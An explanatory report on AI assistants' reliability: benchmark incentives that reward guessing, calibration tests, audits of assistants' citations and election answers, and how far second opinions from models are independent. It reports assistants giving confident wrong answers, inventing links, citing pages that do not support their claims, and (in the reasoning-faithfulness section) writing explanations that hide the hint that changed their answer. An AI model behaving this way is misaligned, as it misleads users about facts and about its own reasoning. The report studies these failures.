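Kalai and colleagues also suggest why models state falsehoods instead of admitting ignorance. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the text is correct.

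A finished assistant could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think it often doesn't because developers compete on tests that give one point for a right answer and zero for any other response. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of ten questions. Under this kind of grading, its expected score is 3 points if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know". If wrong answers lose points instead, as in the threshold scoring described earlier, guessing raises the expected score only above a confidence cut-off. The cut-off is 50% with a penalty of 1 point, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. The ten guesses would have an expected score of −4 with a penalty of 1, and −60 with a penalty of 9.

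OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the older model higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

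*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), a later version of the argument, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered the questions normally, then with a safeguard that generated two answers and declined to respond if they were inconsistent. The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved scores at every error penalty they tried.

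The same experiment is good evidence of overconfidence. Although each question included the scoring rules, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

The experiment is weaker evidence about why models guess. It shows that accuracy grading makes a useful safeguard look bad, but not that developers have rejected such safeguards for this reason. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes two other explanations. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be right about every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer the questions its database and calculator covered and otherwise say "I don't know", so wrong answers aren't inevitable. The other explanation is that people who rate responses during training prefer ones that agree with them. This and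 the argument about grading could both be true, in which case changing the benchmarks would solve only part of the problem.

### Tests that score abstention

Some newer tests do penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower it. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, also tests what models know without any tools.

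Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, reported that the leading models scored slightly above 0. The top score was 33 in April 2026. By November 2026 it was 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version without the questions that had become too easy.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%, but its net score was 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining or answering partially, when it did not get a question right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. The last two columns of the table show what the same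 answers would score with larger penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score (penalty of 1) | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Someone settling a pub argument might reasonably choose Claude Fable 5.1. For someone asking about two medicines, the columns on the right matter more. When Gemini 4 Carbon did answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Fable 5.1. The questions are deliberately hard, so both models should do better on everyday ones.

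A new version of a model may also guess more than the one it replaces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. On factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

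The instructions in AA-Omniscience probably make models look more cautious than they are in ordinary use. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) shows that the prompt tells the model admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. People rarely add this to their own questions, but they could. The *Nature* experiment suggests it would help somewhat, because models declined more often when the question offered a larger reward for declining.

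### Stated confidence in 2026

*ConfidenceBench* tests the probabilities that models give when asked how sure they are. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and requested an answer and a probability. Some questions needed spatial reasoning or precise arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

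Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, so a person whose free plan provides a smaller model may also get less reliable confidence figures.

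A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence figures, and the two can be separated by comparing each score with what a constant confidence figure would have earned. The volunteer got 70.5% right, and stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, so varying the figure by question halved the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right, which gives 0.143 by the same calculation, so varying its figures improved the score by only 28%. The volunteer seems to have had a better sense of which answers were right, but this is a sample of one person.

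Newer models have replaced all of these, and their system cards concentrate on errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucination on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error. It reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to repeat the flagged one. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use because it chose difficult cases. A user could not learn from either measure how much to believe the model when it says it is 90% sure.

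Models may also have seen a test's questions during training. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing scores on its public and private questions across 86 models, and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. Questions about future events avoid the problem, because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. Evaluators can calculate the ECE as usual once the outcomes are known, but by the time enough events have happened, the developer may have replaced the model.

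### Differences between subjects

Good average calibration can hide poor calibration in individual subjects. Suppose an assistant states 80% confidence for every answer, and gets 35 of 50 questions about medicines right and 45 of 50 about leases. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But it is overconfident by 10 percentage points about medicines and underconfident by 10 about leases.

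*ConfidenceBench* found that calibration varied by type of question. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and on recalling words from books, but slightly underconfident on the questions it could hardly know the answer to. In April 2026, models from three companies led the six subject areas of Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark. A patient who wants to know about medicines should therefore look at a model's health score rather than its overall score.

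*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2026 test of five freely downloadable models on 142 factual questions, some general and some specialist. Of the questions they answered, the models got 34.0% of the general ones and 57.4% of the specialist ones wrong. The gap was at least 21 percentage points for every model. However, more than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a set designed around popular misconceptions, so the gap may partly reflect trick questions rather than specialist subjects.

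The wording of the answers was a weak guide to whether they were wrong. About 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but unhedged ones were still wrong 40% of the time, and the AUROC was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and the companies' best models may do better.

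### Vague questions, long answers and matters of opinion

People often leave out details that test questions usually include. Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with its main subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, and only 5.7% of the answers mentioned that something was missing or said what the model had assumed. The models hedged wrong answers to the vague questions about as rarely as wrong answers to the clear ones. A patient who asks whether "the blood pressure one" is safe with ibuprofen may get an equally confident answer about a drug they don't take.

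Most calibration tests also ask for a single short answer, whereas assistants often write several paragraphs containing dozens of claims. Aigazine, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. If each claim in a 30-claim answer had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, the answer would have a 21% chance of containing a mistake. In practice, errors probably cluster, since one false assumption can make several claims wrong. A reader couldn't tell which sentence to check from a single confidence figure for the whole answer.

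Calculating expected calibration error (ECE) requires known correct answers, which don't exist for questions such as whether a tenant should accept a landlord's offer or whether a novel is any good. An assistant that says it is 80% sure about such a question may be giving useful advice, but nobody can check the 80% by counting right and wrong answers.

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified test what models can recall without looking anything up, but many assistants now search the web before answering. Searching can turn an "I don't know" into a correct answer, but it can also lead the assistant to a bad page, or to a good page that it misreports. A model's record on questions answered from memory is weak evidence of how often either problem occurs.

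## Audits of the sources behind answers

Most assistants that search the web attach links to their answers. A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together may get a yes with three links under it. The links make the answer look better supported, but someone has to read the pages to find out whether they support it.

### What a citation adds

Suppose one of the links leads to the manufacturer's leaflet. The patient can read it and check whether it agrees with the answer. They also know who is responsible for the claim, a company that a regulator can punish for a false leaflet. This partly answers the objection that nobody is accountable for an assistant's assertions. If a second assistant agrees but links to the same leaflet, the patient can see that the two answers share a source and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

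A citation can fail in four ways:

- The page doesn't exist.
- The page exists but doesn't support the claim.
- The page supports the claim but is a poor source, such as the blog of a company that sells supplements.
- The page is a good source and supports the claim, but the assistant got its answer from somewhere else and added the link afterwards.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it suits the user's purpose. According to the article, displaying a citation often shows only that the source exists, and not always reliably. Suppose an assistant answers yes to a patient's question and afterwards adds a link to a leaflet that supports the answer. The link does the patient little harm in this case, but it gives a misleading impression of the assistant, which may do much worse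 on a question that no leaflet covers.

Links are useful only if they help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about medicines, gets 90 right, and attaches a working link to every answer. Because every answer has a link, having one doesn't help the user identify the ten wrong answers. Now suppose the user opens every link and finds that the pages support 63 of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. The 64 supported answers are 98% likely to be right, and the other 36 only 75%. An answer that its linked page doesn't support is still probably right in this example, but the user has to check another source to find out.

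### News answers

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to questions about the news. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of four assistants 30 real questions from audiences. The journalists rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant had added.

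They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common one, at 31%, ahead of accuracy at 20%.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |

Gemini raises the totals a good deal. The average for the other three is about 34% for any problem and 18% for sourcing.

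The study's examples include all four kinds of failure. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT each produced plausible links to pages that did not exist. ChatGPT listed figures for China's exports, but many were in neither of the sources it cited, so the Swiss journalist checking them could hardly tell which were real. Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk by presenting jokes from a satirical radio programme as fact. Perplexity put 19 links under an answer about an earthquake in Myanmar but referred to only three. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called references that don't support the claims "ceremonial citations".

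The graders had an interest in the result, because they worked for organisations whose journalism the assistants summarise, and one of those organisations is suing OpenAI. They also asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users do. But they were well placed to notice when an assistant misquoted their own articles. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen to 37%, from 51% in its first test, even though that test used paid versions of some assistants. The companies have since replaced the models, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's products.

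A high error rate doesn't show that people would do better without the assistant. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories roughly three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that a teacher would be ecstatic if students did that well with a search engine.

### Links to pages that do not exist

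Invented references are the best-known failure, partly because courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT made up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten AI systems gave in answer to research questions. It counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. This method will count some real links as invented because the archive is incomplete.

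By this measure, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links. The two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. The difference came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3%, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. For four of OpenAI's simpler models, the archive had no copy of any of the dead links, which suggests that these models sometimes composed addresses instead of copying them from search results.

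Assistants did badly on medicine in a second test, which used experts' questions from 32 fields. Of the links Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave on healthcare and medicine, 17.4% were dead, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. In medicine, 7.1% of GPT-5.1's links and 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were dead.

Companies could prevent most dead links by having models test links before answering. When Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool for this, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each model. A user can also spot a dead link by clicking on it. Neither method shows whether a working page supports the answer.

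### Pages that do not support the claim

Checking whether a source supports a statement requires reading the source, so audits of tens of thousands of citations usually rely on another language model. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used such a system, SourceCheckup, to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their own citations. GPT-4o with web search was among the better models, but about 30% of its individual statements were not supported by its sources.

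The automatic grader seems accurate enough for rough figures like these. It agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time in an earlier version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024).

Newer models have the same weakness when they write research reports. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool and 130 research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. But the share of claims that the pages supported ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

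When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar steps) from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the sources supported fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. A long list of references is therefore a poor sign that a report is well supported, though many readers would find it reassuring.

These scores probably make the reports look worse than they are. The researchers call the measure "factual accuracy", but a true claim also fails if it isn't on the cited page. They also assumed that a link at the end of a passage was meant to support every uncited sentence before it, but some of those sentences may not have depended on the link.

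Some research tools divide the work among several models, so that one searches and takes notes while another writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces how mistakes move through such a system. In one example, the note-taking model cited a document on pension funds for figures that the document didn't support, and the writing model copied the figures and the citation into the report. Comparing the report with the notes wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the two matched. A reader would have to open the original document to find it.

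### Unsuitable pages

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, measured both how well cited pages supported the answers and how good the pages were as sources. They gave ten models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask for expert help on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. A language model then graded 761,495 citations, and its grades agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample. In 30.6% of the citations, the answer misrepresented the page or added claims that weren't there. In 27.1%, the type of page was unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question.

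The two failures rarely occurred together. GPT-5 misrepresented 42% of its sources but chose unsuitable pages only 8% of the time. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 12% and 30%. No model did well on both measures, and the published figures imply that just under half of all citations were both faithful and suitable. A patient using GPT-5 would mainly have needed to check whether the cited page supported the answer, and one using Claude Haiku would have needed to check who wrote the page.

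The rate of unsuitable sources nearly doubled for most models on subjects where bad advice can damage someone's health or finances. Blogs and social media made up 29% of the citations and company websites another 21%, compared with 17.5% for official institutions and 9% for research. Page type is only a rough guide to quality, though, since a pharmacologist's blog may be better than an out-of-date official page.

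Language models may have written some of the cited pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Most came from real users, including one who asked whether an anti-sickness drug and a laxative could be taken together. A detection program classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and AI-written pages can be accurate. Still, a patient who follows the link to check who made the claim may find only another model's output, perhaps with the same errors.

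For the *Washington Post* article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots often made mistakes because they cited inaccurate websites that appeared to be partly AI-written. ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships to supply their chatbots with reliable election information, but these didn't prevent significant errors.

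### Voting rules

Questions about voting rules should be easy for chatbots to answer, because an official page usually has the information. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, an article for the US public radio network NPR published shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported that chatbots were getting these rules wrong.

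The story drew on a test of seven products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. The researchers took questions about 63 close races from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About 33% of Claude's answers, 25% of Copilot's and 10% of ChatGPT's were wrong or outdated.

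Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports the companies' replies to NPR. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through an interface for software developers. The nonprofit replied that those responses were similar to ones it got from Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to produce a particular response and didn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection seems to be aimed at a separate test by NPR, whose reporters pressed five chatbots until four of them suggested candidates. It applies less to the questions about voting rules, which came from people's Google searches.

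Results also depend heavily on the questions and the grading. The nonprofit found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its election questions. In a study by the company Forum AI, described in Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the figure for election questions was nearly 36%.

The 5.9% figure is the most useful one for an individual voter. If checking the election office's website would catch any such error, it is worth doing whenever losing the vote would matter more than 17 times as much as the minute or so the check takes. Most people who intend to vote would presumably say that losing their vote matters that much.

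The phrasing of a question can also change which sources an assistant cites. When the researchers asked about opponents' attacks on a candidate, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31% and partisan outlets also gained. So someone who asks about a rumour may get different sources from someone who asks a neutral question about the same candidate.

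### How often people open the sources

Few people seem to look at the sources. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults. When Google showed an AI summary above its search results, people clicked on a link in the summary in only 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one. Google disputed the method. The data cover summaries on a search page, and people may behave differently with an assistant they have chosen to consult.

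It is often reasonable not to click on a source. Someone who wants to know how tall a mountain is loses little if the answer is wrong. But the 1% figure suggests that people rarely click even when more is at stake, and they can't use a source to catch an error if they don't open it.

With most reference works, a reader who doesn't check the sources can rely to some extent on others who have. Thousands of people may have already read a Wikipedia article, and some will have followed the footnotes and corrected the bad ones. An assistant writes a new answer for each user, so possibly nobody has ever compared a given sentence with the page it cites.

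In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study with doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, some described checking the references a model gave and feeling reassured by them. One used Perplexity because it shows its sources. Checking only that a reference comes from a respectable site catches unsuitable pages, but it doesn't reveal whether the assistant has misreported a respectable one. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, the model with the most suitable sources also often misreported them.

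Some users can't check a source even if they open it. The EBU study found citations to articles behind paywalls. In the voting test, only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

### The reasons a model gives

An assistant can also explain its answer, for instance by saying that two medicines are safe together because the body breaks them down in different ways. Users can treat this as an argument and check it in a reference book, and then it doesn't matter whether the model reached its answer that way. But they may also treat it as a report of what determined the answer, which they have almost no way to check.

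Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer by changing something that affects the answer and seeing whether the model mentions it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the remaining cases, the reasoning gave some other explanation for the answer.

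The evaluation group METR repeated the experiment later in 2025 with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. Their written reasoning nearly always showed that they had used the hints. So a model's written steps are probably better evidence of how it reached its answer when it needs them, as in a long dosage calculation, than when it could have answered at once. Both experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and several companies show users only a summary of the reasoning.

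When a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together, a model can often answer immediately. If the patient's wording showed that they hoped for a yes, and this swayed the answer, the model would probably explain the answer in terms of pharmacology and not mention the wording. Asking the question again in neutral words is a better way to check for this influence than reading the explanation.

### Reliability without transparency

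Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in believing an AI system's results without seeing how it works. They think demands for transparency tend to move the problem elsewhere, because a program that explains an opaque system may itself need explaining. They propose computational reliabilism instead, which holds that a belief based on a system's output is justified if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time, and there is good evidence that it is. The evidence can come from testing the system against known results, from checking that small changes don't disrupt it, from its history of successes and failures, and from experts' knowledge of the field. Durán and Jongsma add that even when a result is trustworthy, what a doctor should do also depends on things like the patient's wishes.

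This seems right for validated, narrow systems. A hospital can test a program that looks for fractures on thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses, keep using the same version, and record its mistakes. A radiologist who relies on it has better grounds than one who trusts an untested program because its explanations sound sensible. Biologists rely on AlphaFold2 in much the same way.

The argument is much weaker for a general assistant, because its record on one subject may not carry over to another and the company can change the model. Web search adds to the difficulty because the answers then depend partly on pages that evaluators never saw, and the mix of pages can change within months. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner report that over their whole voting test, the products cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites, but in October they cited campaign websites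 about two and a half times as often as social media. Even a careful test from the summer would have measured answers based on a different mix of sources from those in October.

A patient who asks a general assistant about two medicines usually can't rely on a validated record of the assistant's accuracy. But they can check the answer against the medicine leaflet, and if the two agree, they no longer need to know how reliable the assistant is.

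## Measurements of whether second opinions are independent

Some answers can't be checked against a leaflet, and finding one takes time. A patient who has just read that two medicines are safe together could ask the same assistant again, try a different assistant, look for a document or ring a pharmacist. Some questions, such as whether a sum is right, can also be checked with a mechanical test. The best check is the one most likely to be right when the first answer is wrong. By that standard, asking the same assistant again is the weakest check, and asking a different one is somewhat better. A good document or a competent person is better still, and a mechanical test is the strongest where one exists. This ranking doesn't account for time, though, and the weaker checks take only seconds.

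### Asking the same assistant again

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers in two new chats. People naturally take a repeated answer as a sign that the model is sure, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether it is also a sign that the model is right. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course had OpenAI's models answer each question 50 times, for a total of 265,000 answers. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

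On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was right in 52% of those cases (margin of error 44% to 60%), compared with 48% of all cases. So seeing the model give the same answer 40 times out of 50 should have raised a user's confidence by only about four percentage points. The same figures imply that the most common answer was right only about 35% of the time when agreement was lower, so frequent changes in a model's answer are a useful warning sign.

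GPT-4.1 is an old model, from April 2025, and a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys. Ding also ran a small check on newer models from Anthropic, asking 48 of the science questions ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement questions. The reliability of a repeated answer seems to depend a good deal on the model, and it isn't always higher for the larger model.

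Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options rather than on the science. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56% of the questions. Someone who asks an assistant to choose between options can run the same test by asking again with the options in a different order.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined why models repeat wrong answers. In five downloadable models, including versions of Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, nearly all the agreement on wrong answers was what would be expected if each question had its own most likely wrong answer and the model drew from the same odds every time. Asking more often can't correct such errors. If a model has a 70% chance of wrongly answering yes to a particular yes-or-no question, someone who asks 11 times and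 takes the majority answer will be wrong 92% of the time, and may feel much surer of the answer than someone who asks once.

Many current assistants write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested each of two Qwen3 models with this reasoning switched on and off, changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, for example, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of questions they got right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. A user of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer mistakes, but asking again is less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

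Asking the opposite question is a better use of a second attempt. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave 15 downloadable models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", one claim at a time. A model that accepts both claims has made a mistake, and anyone can see this without knowing the answer. When two models both accepted a false claim, they also both accepted its true opposite in 30% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

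A patient could ask in one new chat whether two medicines are safe together, and in another whether they are dangerous together. If the assistant says yes both times, at least one answer is wrong. A yes and a no would be much weaker evidence that the assistant is right, because a model can be consistently wrong. The models in this test had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so today's assistants probably contradict themselves less often.

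### Asking another assistant

Assistants from different companies may be less independent than they seem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. In one dataset, 71 models each answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. Pairs that were both wrong matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong options. In another dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

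Models from the same company overlapped more, but accuracy made a bigger difference. In the first dataset, sharing a company added about two percentage points to the overlap, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added more than five. Kim and colleagues did not establish why. One likely reason is that strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes are on questions with an especially tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key, and other strong models get those wrong too. Companies also train their models on much of the same text.

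Product names are a poor guide to whether two models are independent. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. Someone who compared their answers would have mistaken what was effectively a single opinion for two separate ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a group of models is worth, using a standard formula from survey statistics:

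independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail on the same questions. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. r was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated models could not raise this above 2.6.

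By the same formula, a user who consults two such models gets the equivalent of about 1.4 independent opinions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors had a correlation of 0.60, the figure was only 1.25. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 rough numerical estimates from different small models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, because the models tended to be wrong about the same quantities in the same direction.

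A second opinion can be more independent if it comes from a different kind of model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models pick the better of two responses. Errors by leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a downloadable one was only 0.07. But the downloadable models were also less accurate, which makes their second opinions less useful.

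Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that combines the two considerations. If the first model accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the second accepts a share p₂, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected from unrelated errors, and the second is the extra overlap. Suppose a user's assistant accepts 20 of every 100 false claims. The table compares five possible second models. The error rates are invented, but the correlations above zero come from the two studies.

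| Second model | False claims it accepts | Correlation with the first | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| Weaker, nearly independent | 30% | 0.07 | 7.3% |
| Fully independent | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |

Switching to an equally accurate second model from another family barely reduces the number of false claims that neither model catches. Halving the second model's error rate reduces it more. The weaker model catches more false claims than an equally accurate one from either family, but it also rejects more correct answers.

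Switching families had a similarly small effect. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the models' verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both methods inferred verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of asking for an answer, so the exact figures may not carry over to a chat.

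Models also resemble each other on questions that have no right answer. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, had models pick the most important sentences in web documents and compared their picks with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document, each model and each reader picked 14 of 70 sentences. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which were more alike than most pairs of models, had 8.7 picks in common, while two readers had 4.1. Someone who wants a second view of what matters in a long report would probably learn more from a colleague than from another leading assistant.

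### When every model is wrong

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured the all-wrong rate, which is the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. This rate limits how accurate a person can be by asking several assistants and then voting or picking the best answer. If all the models are wrong on the same 5% of questions, no way of choosing among their answers can be right more than 95% of the time.

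Chen proves that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine this rate. For example, in both groups of three models below, each model gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and any two models in a group share ten mistakes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong on | 20 | 20 |
| Any two models are both wrong on | 10 | 10 |
| All three models are wrong on | 10 | 0 |
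| The majority is right on | 90 | 70 |
| All three models agree on | 70 | 70 |
| A unanimous answer is right | 86% of the time | 100% of the time |

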